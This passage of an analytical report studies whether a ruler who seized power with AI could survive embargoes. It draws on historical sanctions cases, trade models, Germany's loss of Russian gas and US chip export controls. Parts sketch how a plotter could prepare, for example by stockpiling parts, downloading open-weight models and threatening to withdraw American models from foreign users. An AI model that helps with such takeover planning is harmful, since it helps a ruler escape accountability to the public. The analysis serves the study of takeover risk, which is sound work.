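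South Africa could not make high-performance jet engines, which only five countries had produced. It rebuilt old French fighters with new wings and electronics, but kept them out of combat in Angola because their engines were too weak to match the Soviet-built aircraft there. It also lacked an electronics industry able to make guidance systems for advanced missiles.

One reason was a shortage of skilled people. Only 9% of South Africa's workers were skilled, compared with an average of 33% in other industrialised countries. The CIA blamed this on unequal schooling for Black South Africans, so apartheid had created part of the shortage that made the country dependent on foreigners. Engineers and other professionals also tended to emigrate during periods of unrest.

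South Africa built six nuclear bombs, which it later dismantled. Their simple design required far less precision engineering than a modern jet engine. A government may therefore be able to make a weapon that deters invasion long before it can make everything its air force wants.

### Trade sanctions or loss of credit

In July 1985, after months of protests against apartheid, the American bank Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. Much of the country's foreign debt was due within a year, so borrowers had to repay loans they had expected to renew. The rand collapsed, and in September the government stopped repayments on $13.6 billion, about 60% of its foreign debt.

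A country can invest more than it saves only if foreigners provide the difference. South Africa had received foreign capital worth about 2% of its national output each year, and after 1985 about the same amount flowed out. It therefore had to cut investment, raise saving, or both, by a total of about 4% of output.

Coulibaly's *Effects of Financial Autarky and Integration* compares South Africa's economy from 1985 to 1993 with what would have happened if earlier growth rates had continued. On average, investment was about 26% lower and output per worker 9.5% lower. The damage from sanctions is hard to isolate in these figures because gold, the country's main export, was selling for about half its 1980 price and political unrest was frightening investors. In Coulibaly's economic model, limiting a country's ability to borrow reduces output by only about 3.5%.

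Trade sanctions had less effect on the economy as a whole. Evenett (2002) found in *The Impact of Economic Sanctions on South African Exports* that a 1986 American law reduced US imports from South Africa by a third. But Coulibaly shows that the country's total exports and imports continued to grow because other customers and suppliers replaced those that left. The loss of credit was harder to escape. Hirsch observed in *The Origins and Implications of South Africa's Continuing Financial Crisis* that four years after the crisis began, the country's foreign finances showed no sign of returning to normal.

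The evidence therefore suggests that credit was the more damaging loss. However, the banks cut off lending largely to protect their own money, before the toughest government sanctions, so the loss of credit was only partly a sanction. And losing credit hurts a country only if it was relying on new loans. South Africa was relying on them, but Rhodesia gained by defaulting in 1965. The United States also depends on foreign capital, but it borrows in dollars, which a ruler in Washington could create.

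South Africa began to dismantle apartheid in 1990. Economists still disagree about how much sanctions contributed, because the government also faced an uprising, and the end of the Cold War had made it less afraid of its communist-backed opponents.

### German fuel and rubber

Germany had a large supply of first-rate engineers and chemists, which South Africa lacked. The Nazi government was short of foreign currency and feared a repeat of the British blockade of the First World War. In 1936 Adolf Hitler ordered a four-year programme to prepare the army and the economy for war. Fuel and rubber were among its priorities, and he wrote that the cost of producing them did not matter.

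Most German synthetic fuel came from hydrogenation, which combines coal with hydrogen at high temperature and pressure. The chemical company IG Farben had been making petrol this way since the 1920s, but it cost several times as much as imported petrol. In December 1933 the government guaranteed the company its costs plus a profit if it expanded production. The plants used enormous amounts of coal and steel, which the army and other industries also wanted.

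Germany still imported well over half of its oil when the war began in 1939, but by early 1944 synthetic plants were producing about half of its oil products and more than nine-tenths of its aviation fuel. Sparks's claim that synthetic fuel never became a significant part of Germany's supply is therefore too harsh. But Germany had replaced imports from many sources with production at a few large sites, which were easy targets. Allied bombers began to attack the plants systematically in May 1944, and by September output of aviation fuel had fallen by more than 90%.

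Synthetic rubber was more successful. IG Farben made it from coal and lime, and opened its first large factory in 1937. By 1943 production exceeded 100,000 tonnes a year and met nearly all of Germany's needs. At first, synthetic rubber cost several times as much as natural rubber. Heavy tyres still needed some natural rubber, which ships smuggled from Asia through the blockade.

Germany still had other shortages. It produced about 83% of its own food in the late 1930s, up from 68% a decade earlier, but only a little over half of its fats. It bought much of its iron ore from Sweden and oil from Romania. The Soviet Union sent grain and oil until Germany invaded it in 1941. Much of Germany's wartime supply then came from the countries it occupied, where its army took food, metals and millions of forced labourers.

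Of these four countries, Germany comes closest to what very capable AI might make possible, because its scientists found ways to make scarce materials out of common ones. This took about ten years and a great deal of coal, steel and labour. The scientists could not make metals such as tungsten and chromium, so Germany kept importing them from Portugal, Spain and Turkey during the war.

### North Korea on very little

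Self-reliance has been North Korea's official doctrine for decades. Its best-known domestic product is vinalon, a stiff synthetic fibre that a Korean chemist helped invent in 1939. North Korea began mass-producing it in 1961 from its own coal and limestone. Vinalon reduced the country's need for imported cotton, but making it used so much electricity that the main factory closed during the power shortages of the 1990s.

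Soviet and Chinese aid had supported North Korea's self-reliance all along. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, North Korea lost the cheap oil it needed to make fertiliser and run farm machinery. Harvests shrank, floods worsened the shortage, and a famine in the later 1990s killed somewhere between a few hundred thousand and more than two million people. The ruling family stayed in power, and the country tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

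North Korea shut its borders in January 2020 in response to the pandemic, a rare case of a sanctioned country closing itself off. Its recorded trade with China fell by almost 90%, from $2.8 billion in 2019 to $0.3 billion in 2021, though crude oil probably continued to arrive from China by pipeline. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's economy shrank by 4.5% in 2020 and hardly at all in 2021, but there is little direct evidence for those estimates. In 2022 North Korea tested more missiles than in any previous year.

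North Korea's people have suffered greatly, and their average income is about a thirtieth of South Korea's. But the government gives priority to the army, the weapons programme and a small elite in the capital, which together need far less than the country's 26 million people. China supplies much of what they cannot get at home, because it does not want the state on its border to collapse.

### Which shortages AI could ease

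All four governments replaced many ordinary manufactured goods, and those that made fuel from coal did so at great expense. All four still relied on foreign suppliers, and Germany also seized supplies from conquered territory. Complex machinery was usually the hardest to replace, although Germany was a major exporter of machine tools.

China was a larger country and had few allies for a time. Western countries restricted trade with it from 1950, and the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in 1960. China still tested an atomic bomb in 1964, and the CIA counted it among the five countries that made high-performance jet engines. A poor country can therefore develop advanced industries under embargo if it is big enough and has enough time. But China had already received Soviet designs, equipment and training, and its engines remained well behind the best foreign ones.

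AI would help most where the main obstacle was a lack of expertise, and less where a country had no ore, could not get equipment or depended on another government's cooperation.

| What was missing | Main cause | What very capable AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable output from Sasol's first plant | Inexperience with the process | It could shorten years of troubleshooting |
| South African jet engines | Too few engineers; no specialised factories | It could speed up design, but someone must still build and test the engines |
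| Spare parts and machines in Rhodesia | Scarce foreign currency, few machine makers and a small market | It could design parts, but making them needs suitable metals and machine tools |
| German oil and rubber | No natural supply | It could find substitutes, if there is enough energy and raw material |
| German tungsten and chromium | Too little ore | It could help to find ore or use less, but could not make the metals |
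| Investment in South Africa | Lost foreign loans | Faster growth could eventually provide more savings |
| Rhodesia's route to the sea | Neighbours' decisions | Very little, unless it gave the ruler a way to bargain or threaten |

The table covers AI mainly as a source of expertise. Robots that could build factories would ease more of these shortages, because they could make machine tools and use them to make more robots. Existing factories would still have to build the first robots, and those factories need parts from abroad. A ruler who stockpiled those parts before seizing power, as Smith stockpiled petrol, would have more time to find or make replacements.

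North Korea's leaders can feed and equip a large army at low cost because soldiers can live on very little. A ruler who depended on an army of machines would need fewer of the goods these regimes learned to make and more of the goods they had to buy, such as advanced electronics.

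## Economic models of a country cut off from trade

Rhodesia, South Africa, Nazi Germany and North Korea never lost all their foreign trade, so economists use models to estimate what that would cost. In the best-known model, a large country loses only one or two percent of its income if it stops trading with other countries. But the loss can be many times larger if even one import is hard to replace.

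### The income lost in autarky

Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that a whole family of trade models leads to the same simple formula, which needs only two numbers. One is λ, the share of a country's spending that goes on home-produced goods. The other is the trade elasticity, ε, which measures how strongly imports respond to their cost. If ε is 4, a 1% rise in the cost of foreign goods reduces spending on them by about 4% relative to spending on home goods. The share of income that the country would lose by moving to autarky is

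1 − λ^(1/ε).

With ε = 4, a country that spends 90% of its money at home would lose 1 − 0.9^(1/4), or about 2.6%, of its income. One that spends only 60% at home would lose about 12%.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose foreign goods become slightly more expensive, by *p* percent. Real income falls by (1 − λ) × *p* percent, because imports make up 1 − λ of spending. Buyers also switch towards home goods, which raises λ by ε × (1 − λ) × *p* percent. Real income therefore falls by 1/ε percent for each 1% rise in λ. Adding up these small steps until λ reaches 1, when the country buys nothing abroad, gives the formula.

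A lower ε means a bigger loss, because buyers who barely react to higher import prices must find the imports hard to replace. With ε = 1, the country that spends 60% at home would lose 40% of its income.

In 2000, imports made up 7% of total spending by firms and households in the United States. Using values of ε between 5 and 10, Arkolakis and colleagues calculated that ending all foreign trade would reduce US income by 0.7% to 1.4%. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare estimated the loss for many countries in a 2014 handbook chapter. In the simplest version of the model, the loss was about 2% for the United States and about 8% for small open economies such as Belgium, Hungary and Ireland. When they allowed for many industries that buy parts and materials from one another, the loss rose to about 8% for the United States and roughly half of all income for Belgium and Hungary.

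The estimates differ so much because the simplest version treats all imports alike. In practice, some industries depend on foreign goods that have few substitutes, and when those goods become more expensive, so does everything domestic firms make with them.

Both versions also compare an economy that has settled into trading with one that has settled into autarky, so they leave out much of what a sudden embargo would do, such as the bankruptcies and unemployment during the transition. The simple formula assumes that a country's imports and exports are equal in value, whereas the United States imports far more than it exports. It also leaves out any investment and know-how that would have come from abroad.

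### An input that costs little and has few substitutes

The formula assumes that the last foreign good a country gives up is as easy to replace as the first. Economists measure ease of replacement with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is 0.5 and gas becomes 10% more expensive relative to labour, firms use about 5% less gas per worker. If σ is zero, they need the inputs in fixed proportions, as a carmaker needs one steering wheel per car.

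In the simplest model covered by the trade formula, σ equals ε + 1, so an ε of 4 implies a σ of 5. Home goods are then good substitutes for all imports, which may be a reasonable assumption for shirts and furniture but not for a bottleneck input.

Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, use a small model of production to show how much σ matters. Suppose an imported input accounts for 1% of costs, and the country can get only a fraction *g* of its usual supply while keeping all its other workers, machines and materials. Output, as a fraction of its earlier level, is then

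[0.01 × *g*^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.99]^(σ/(σ−1)).

If the supply halves and σ is 0.5, both exponents equal −1. The bracket is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 = 1.01, and output is 1/1.01, a fall of about 1%. If σ is 0.1, the first exponent is −9, and 0.5 to the power of −9 is 512. The bracket is then 5.12 + 0.99 = 6.11. Raising that to the power of −1/9 gives 0.82, so output falls by 18%. If σ is zero, output halves, because half of the country's workers and machines have nothing to work with.

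The same calculation for smaller and larger cuts gives these falls in output:

| Elasticity of substitution | Supply falls by 20% | Supply falls by 50% | Supply falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 1% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 18% | 83% |
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 90% |

With σ at 0.1, a country that smuggles in half of its usual supply avoids most of the damage it would suffer with only a tenth. Foreign governments would therefore have to block nearly all of the supply to do the most harm. A total cut-off is ruinous even with σ at 0.5, because losing 99% of the supply would halve output in this model, and output would fall towards zero as the rest ran out.

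Some of these results look implausible, though. When the supply halves and σ is 0.1, the price of the input rises to well over a hundred times its old level, and buyers spend 84% of the country's income on it. Moll and colleagues recommend checking the prices and spending shares that any forecast implies. One input would rarely absorb most of a country's income, because at such prices firms would redesign products and smugglers would take enormous risks. An estimate that implies such spending probably uses a σ that is too low for anything longer than a brief emergency.

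Many bottleneck inputs also wear out slowly. Unlike gas, which is gone once a factory burns it, an imported machine keeps running after its maker stops selling to the country. If each machine lasts five years and equal numbers wear out every year, the country loses a fifth of them after one year, half after two and a half, and nine-tenths after four and a half. With σ at 0.1, output would be down by less than 1% after one year and by 83% after four and a half. A ruler could look safe for the first year or two of such an embargo and use that time to find a replacement for the machines.

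### Germany without Russian gas

Economists could compare such a model with events after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Germany got more than half of its gas from Russia and had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by ship. On 7 March, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues forecast in *What if?* (2022) what would happen if Russian energy stopped arriving. They assumed that other suppliers could replace little of the gas and that power stations could save some by burning coal, which would leave households and the rest of the economy with 30% less gas.

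Their most detailed model followed goods through 30 industries in 40 countries and gave a loss of only 0.2 to 0.3% of national spending. They did not fully trust its elasticities, so they also used a simpler model with the elasticity σ set at 0.1, lower than most studies had found, which gave a loss of 2.2% of output. They settled on a range of 0.5% to 3%, which left some room for effects they had not modelled.

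A quick check gives a similar figure. The loss is roughly the average of gas's share of spending before and after the cut, multiplied by the size of the cut in logarithms. Gas made up 1.2% of German spending. If that share quadrupled to 4.8%, the average would be 3%. A 30% cut is 0.36 in logarithms, so the loss would be 3% × 0.36, or about 1%.

Many Germans found this hard to believe. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether the country wanted to "destroy our entire economy", and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on such models. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations forecast losses of 6 to 12% or more. The fear was a cascade in which a gas shortage would stop glassmaking, a glass shortage would stop the bottling of medicines, and so on through the economy.

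Russia cut its gas deliveries sharply in June 2022, and deliveries through the main pipeline stopped at the end of August. German output still grew by nearly 2% in 2022, although it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Between July 2022 and March 2023, industry used 26% less gas than in earlier years. If σ had been zero, industrial production would have fallen by about as much as gas use, but it hardly changed overall. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals did fall by nearly 20%, but this did not cause production in other industries to fall.

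The outcome rules out the most alarming forecasts. As Moll and colleagues point out, anyone who believes that losing the gas reduced Germany's output by 12% must also believe that the economy would otherwise have grown by about 12%. A loss of 0.5% is much harder to distinguish from one of 3%, because nobody knows how much the economy would have grown with Russian gas. Moll and Schularick also helped write the original forecast, so they were evaluating their own work.

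The German case is weaker evidence about autarky than it looks, because Germany could still import gas from other countries. The lost Russian gas amounted to 41% of Germany's earlier consumption, but extra imports, above all from Norway, replaced 33 percentage points of that. Germany also put more gas into storage than usual, and its consumption fell by about 20%. In the small model with σ at 0.1, using 20% less gas reduces output by 0.7%, while using 41% less would reduce it by about 8%. The extra imports may therefore have spared Germany most of the damage.

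Trade also prevented the feared spread of shortages from one industry to the next. Making ammonia takes a lot of gas, so BASF made less of it in Germany and brought it in from its plants abroad, including in the United States. This was in effect a way of importing gas. A country under a complete embargo could not import such substitutes, so a shortage in one industry would be more likely to spread to others.

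In a comment published with the 2023 paper, the economist James Hamilton also objected that the small model assumes every worker and machine stays busy when gas runs short, which rules out a recession. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, Americans spent more on petrol and bought fewer cars, leaving carmakers' workers and factories idle. Hamilton accepts that little of this happened in Germany in 2022, partly because people could turn down their heating without changing what else they bought. After a coup, frightened households and firms might well cut their spending on many things at once.

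Germany's industry has done worse since then. Between February 2022 and March 2026, production fell by 15.2% in energy-intensive industries and by 9.5% in industry as a whole, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Energy-intensive industries in Germany see 15-percent production fall*. Energy-intensive industries make up about a sixth of the total, so production in the rest must have fallen by around 8%. Strong Chinese competition and weak demand contributed to the decline, along with expensive energy. But a first-year forecast cannot show whether companies will keep investing in a country that has lost a cheap supply.

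### What AI could change in these models

Very capable AI could offset the loss of trade by raising the productivity of a country's own workers and machines. If autarky costs a country 12% of its income, productivity has to rise by about 14% to restore that income. A rise of 1.5% would be enough to make up for the American losses that Arkolakis and colleagues calculated. An economy growing by 10% a year because of AI would recover the smaller loss within a few months and the larger one in less than two years. It would still be poorer than if it had kept both the AI and the trade, but a ruler might not mind that.

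Higher productivity does much less to relieve a bottleneck. In the case where the supply of an input halves and σ is 0.1, output falls to 82% of its old level. If AI then doubled what every other worker, machine and material could do, output would rise only to 83%, because the shortage of that input would still limit production.

AI would help far more by finding a substitute for the input or a way to use less of it. If researchers found enough alternatives to raise σ from 0.1 to 0.5, the loss would shrink from 18% to 1%. If they halved the amount of the input each product needs, the loss would disappear. A modest advance in the relevant branch of chemistry or engineering could therefore help a country under embargo more than doubling productivity everywhere else.

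Substitution gets easier with time, even without AI. A glassmaker cannot switch a furnace from gas to oil overnight, but some German companies managed it within months. Substitution is also easier for a whole economy than for a single factory. If a factory cannot replace a scarce input, its customers can often buy something else, and its workers can move to firms that need less of that input. An AI system that searched through designs and suppliers could speed up these adjustments, at least where the delay comes from not knowing what to try.

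Cheap robot labour would change which goods are worth importing. Rich countries import clothes and assembled electronics largely because wages are lower abroad. If robots could do that work at home for less, the country would bring some of it back before any embargo began. If this raised the share of spending on home goods from 60% to 80%, with ε still at 4, the cost of autarky would fall from 12% to 5.4% of income.

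But ε would probably not stay at 4, because the country would stop importing the goods that were easiest to make at home and keep importing the difficult ones, such as rare metals and specialised machines. If ε fell to about 1.75, autarky would cost 12% again, even though the country imported half as much as before. A falling import bill is therefore poor evidence that losing trade would do a country less harm.

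Faster growth could also create new bottlenecks. A larger economy needs more copper wire, bearings and advanced chips, and AI systems and robots use a lot of these themselves. In the earlier example, an input makes up 1% of costs and σ is 0.1. If foreign suppliers kept selling the usual amount of that input but no more, and AI doubled everything else in the economy, output would rise by 64%. A second doubling would bring output to only 67% above its starting level, and further doublings would add almost nothing. Foreign governments might not have to cut off a fast-growing country, since limiting sales to last year's level would soon slow its growth.

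Better substitutes could raise that ceiling, so the outcome depends on whether AI relieves shortages faster than growth creates them. Economists cannot determine this from the models, because they have to choose a value for σ and have little evidence about how quickly AI would raise it for any particular material or machine.

Even a country that knows how to make a substitute for an import needs time to build the plant. Germany decided to build terminals for liquefied gas soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Although it used well-known technology, had plenty of money and treated the work as urgent, the first terminal didn't open until 17 December, almost ten months after the war began. That winter, the new terminals supplied gas equal to only about 3% of Germany's earlier consumption. A new chemical works or engine factory usually takes years to build, and robots that could work through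 the night would still have to wait for concrete to set.

Stockpiles can cover part of the wait. Germany finished the winter of 2022–23 with its gas stores about 65% full. Moll and colleagues calculate that the stores would have been 25% full if Russian gas had stopped at the start of April 2022, because households need little heating in summer. But if a new plant takes three years to build and the stockpile lasts one, the country has to get through two years with σ close to its low short-run value.

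### National income and the goods a ruler needs

All these models measure the income or output of a whole country, so a lost holiday abroad counts the same as a lost shipment of ammunition that costs the same amount. A ruler with an automated army and civil service needs only a small part of what the country buys.

Suppose the goods that the ruler needs normally take up a tenth of national income and the country can make all of them at home. Even if losing all trade halved the country's income, those goods would take up only a fifth of what remained. The ruler could pay for them by letting everyone else get poorer, as North Korea's leaders have done. The ruler could then manage even the worst losses estimated for Belgium or Hungary, though they would be disastrous for the public.

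The opposite can also happen if losing one cheap imported part stops the ruler's robots but at first barely affects national income figures.

How much a shortage hurts the ruler depends on how much of the scarce input others use. If the regime normally takes 10% of the supply and the supply halves, it can still take its full amount, leaving civilian users with 56% less. The shortage could still hurt the regime, because those users may include the power stations and repair shops that serve it. If the regime's own machines normally take 80% of the supply, the same cut would leave more than a third of them idle even if the ruler seized everything that remained.

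## Evidence from chip export controls on how far AI depends on foreign supply

A ruler who replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems would need advanced chips to run them, and no country can yet make the best ones alone. The United States has restricted China's access to these chips since 2022. These restrictions are the closest thing to a test of what would happen if foreign governments cut off a ruler's supply. China has kept building capable AI, but it has had far less computing power than the United States and has relied on many foreign parts.

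### The suppliers of one chip

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that supply them with data. American companies such as Nvidia design most of the leading chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic dies, using lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes those machines.

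Taiwan produces about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to Geopolitical Monitor's *East Asia Semiconductors Will Decide the Next US-China Arms Race*, and virtually all leading AI chips, according to Lawfare. Both figures may be slightly out of date, because TSMC now also makes advanced chips in Arizona. But that does not replace the rest of Taiwan's industry. Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* counts more than 300 Taiwanese companies, which also design chips, make the masks that carry the circuit patterns, and package and test the finished product.

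| Stage | Main suppliers | What would happen if they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google and other American companies | Factories could keep making existing designs |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, Netherlands (the only maker) | Chip factories would keep running until they needed parts or repairs, but nobody could equip new ones |
| Making the logic dies | TSMC, Taiwan (about 90% of the most advanced chips) | Deliveries of new chips would nearly stop within weeks |
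| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea (about four-fifths in 2025); Micron, United States | Assembly would stop when stocks ran out, probably within months |
| Specialised chemicals and silicon wafers | Mostly Japanese companies | Factories would stop when stocks ran out, probably within months |

Taiwan could therefore act fastest, while a Dutch ban on new machines might take years to have much effect. The ruler would not notice either measure at first, because chips already in data centres would keep working. Cloud companies usually plan for servers to last five or six years.

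The ruler would fall behind other countries much sooner. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI also reports that the amount sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If someone seized power in Washington with 72% of the world's computing power and could add no more, while the world total grew at that rate, the American share would drop to 29% after one year (0.72 ÷ 2.5) and to 12% after two.

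In practice the share would probably fall more slowly, because chip production elsewhere would suffer too. TSMC's factories use American machines and software, and many of its most valuable orders come from American designers. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could stop a ruler in Washington from getting new chips, but that ruler could seriously damage those countries' chip industries in return.

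### Four years of controls on China

The first American controls, issued on 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them (Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*, 2022). The United States also extended its foreign direct product rules, which apply American licence requirements to goods that foreigners make with American technology. Under these rules, TSMC may need permission from Washington to make a chip in Taiwan for a Chinese customer. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell an EUV machine to China.

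The controls left large gaps. Nvidia designed weaker chips that fell just below the limits, and about a million of its chips legally reached China in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, reportedly made 200,000 that year. In December 2024 Washington issued rules meant to impair China's ability to make advanced chips and added 140 names to its trade blacklist, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. By then Chinese companies had stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

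Smugglers supplied much of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought in computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which first shipped in 2022. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China. One smuggling route, through Malaysia, is partly visible in trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China.

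The US government has also loosened the controls at times. From February 2026, it let Nvidia sell small numbers of its H200 chip to some Chinese customers. Those sales made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July, according to Huxiu's article *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* ("Huawei doesn't have enough AI chips to sell", 2026).

### What Chinese factories can make

ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reported that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers were overtaking Nvidia in their home market by mid-2026. Nvidia lost the market mainly because two governments kept its best products out, so the shift is weaker evidence of successful import replacement than it appears. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said that the company's supply of chips fell far short of Chinese demand and urged suppliers to work faster. Huxiu reported that the quoted price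 of one model rose by 20 to 50% in two months.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power.

Even that output depends on foreign supplies. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, according to a teardown. Of the 1.5 million chips expected in 2026, about 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can make, and only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The stockpile is likely to run out this year, so HBM is a bottleneck for Huawei.

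The other main obstacle is lithography. Without EUV machines, Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, has to print fine circuits in several passes with older machines, which is slower and produces more faulty chips. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to have its own advanced machines before 2030. It expects Huawei's output to stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied would raise this to only about 11%.

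Bernstein, an investment research firm, is far more optimistic about China and expects the country's capacity to make AI chips to exceed its demand for them by 2028, Forkast reports. The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Chinese companies could meet domestic demand and still produce a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does. But Huawei's current shortages make a surplus within two years look unlikely.

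A ruler may not need to match Nvidia's output to stay in power. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia is making in 2026. China would then be about four years behind the leader but still have a very large number of chips.

The controls have probably also strengthened Huawei. Nvidia has warned its investors that its exclusion from China helps competitors win customers and software developers there. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has released tools that let programmers use the same code on Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. Sanctions similarly helped Rhodesia's manufacturers, though they still relied on foreign machines. SMIC also relies on foreign machines, which it bought before the controls tightened.

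### A small gap between models

Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American leaders despite having much less computing power. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the gap may now grow to as much as nine months. If that is roughly the result of four years of controls, a ruler facing a similar embargo could expect models about as capable as the best foreign ones were a year earlier.

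But the gap between models understates how much the controls have held China back. A company needs a great deal of computing power to train a model, then additional computing power for each copy it runs. A ruler replacing a million officials would care about how many copies could run at once. China's roughly 10% share of the world's computing power is therefore a better guide to the size of its potential AI workforce than the nine-month gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

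Chinese developers kept up partly through clever engineering and partly by using American technology in ways the chip controls did not cover. They rented chips in other countries and trained their models on the output of American models.

### Rented chips

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could usually rent Nvidia chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre without breaking American rules. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates leave out such access because it was generally legal. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then issued a rule to stop companies from using "remote computing arrangements" to get around the chip controls (BIS 2026).

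The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

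"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips. The rule adds together the capacity of data centres that an operator runs as one, so the operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between them.

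Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials feared that the chips would end up in China. Many American-owned businesses are exempt from this requirement.

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers (Faisal, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, 2026). It usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, might have to delay its next flagship model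 into 2027.

Anonymous insiders made these predictions a week after the rule took effect, and Moonshot may find other chips. But switching to Chinese chips is not easy. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, could not complete the training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

A regime can rely much less on chips it rents abroad than on chips it owns. To disable chips the regime owns, a foreign government has to attack them or wait for them to wear out. If the chips are rented in another country, that country's government can order the data centre to disconnect the regime the same day.

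### Copying the output of foreign models

In distillation, developers train a model on a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and government records and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into industry. In one early example, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and made 10,750 training examples in two languages for a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They could then reuse the examples without paying OpenAI again.

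An American official told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since American officials want tighter controls and Chinese developers want credit for their own work.

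Z.AI's next flagship model is late partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, one person told Reuters. The delay is some evidence that distillation matters, but it doesn't show that Z.AI depended on it for most of its progress. Distillation also cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and developers still need chips to train and run the copy. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on distillation too much would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

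Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A ruler who already had a good open-weight model could keep using it under any embargo, as long as there were chips to run it on.

### Withdrawing a model

Most of the strongest American models are not open. Customers send requests to the developer's servers, so the developer, or a government with power over it, can cut them off. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July, according to the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Anthropic had released one of them, Fable 5, to the public only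 days before. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* attributes the order to the discovery of a way around the model's safeguards and notes that the shutdown affected all users.

The order was a response to a safety problem, so it is weak evidence of how a government would act to punish a foreign ruler. But it shows that a government can cut off access to a leading model much faster than it can exhaust a country's stock of chips. A ruler whose ministries ran on a model in American data centres could lose most of the civil service within hours.

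Rhodium Group reports that the shutdown also made other governments and companies more interested in open-weight models, because nobody can revoke access to them. Threatening to withdraw a model may therefore work best the first time. A plotter who saw the events of June would probably download an open model before seizing power, even if it was less capable.

A plotter who took over in Washington could turn this kind of pressure on other countries by threatening to withdraw American models from foreign companies and ministries that depended on them. That threat might discourage their governments from imposing sanctions.

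### Robots and Chinese magnets

AI systems that write reports or watch cameras need only chips, electricity and a network. Replacing soldiers, mechanics and factory workers also takes robots. As of late 2026, robots can do some repetitive factory jobs well but are far from being able to run a power station or hold a city.

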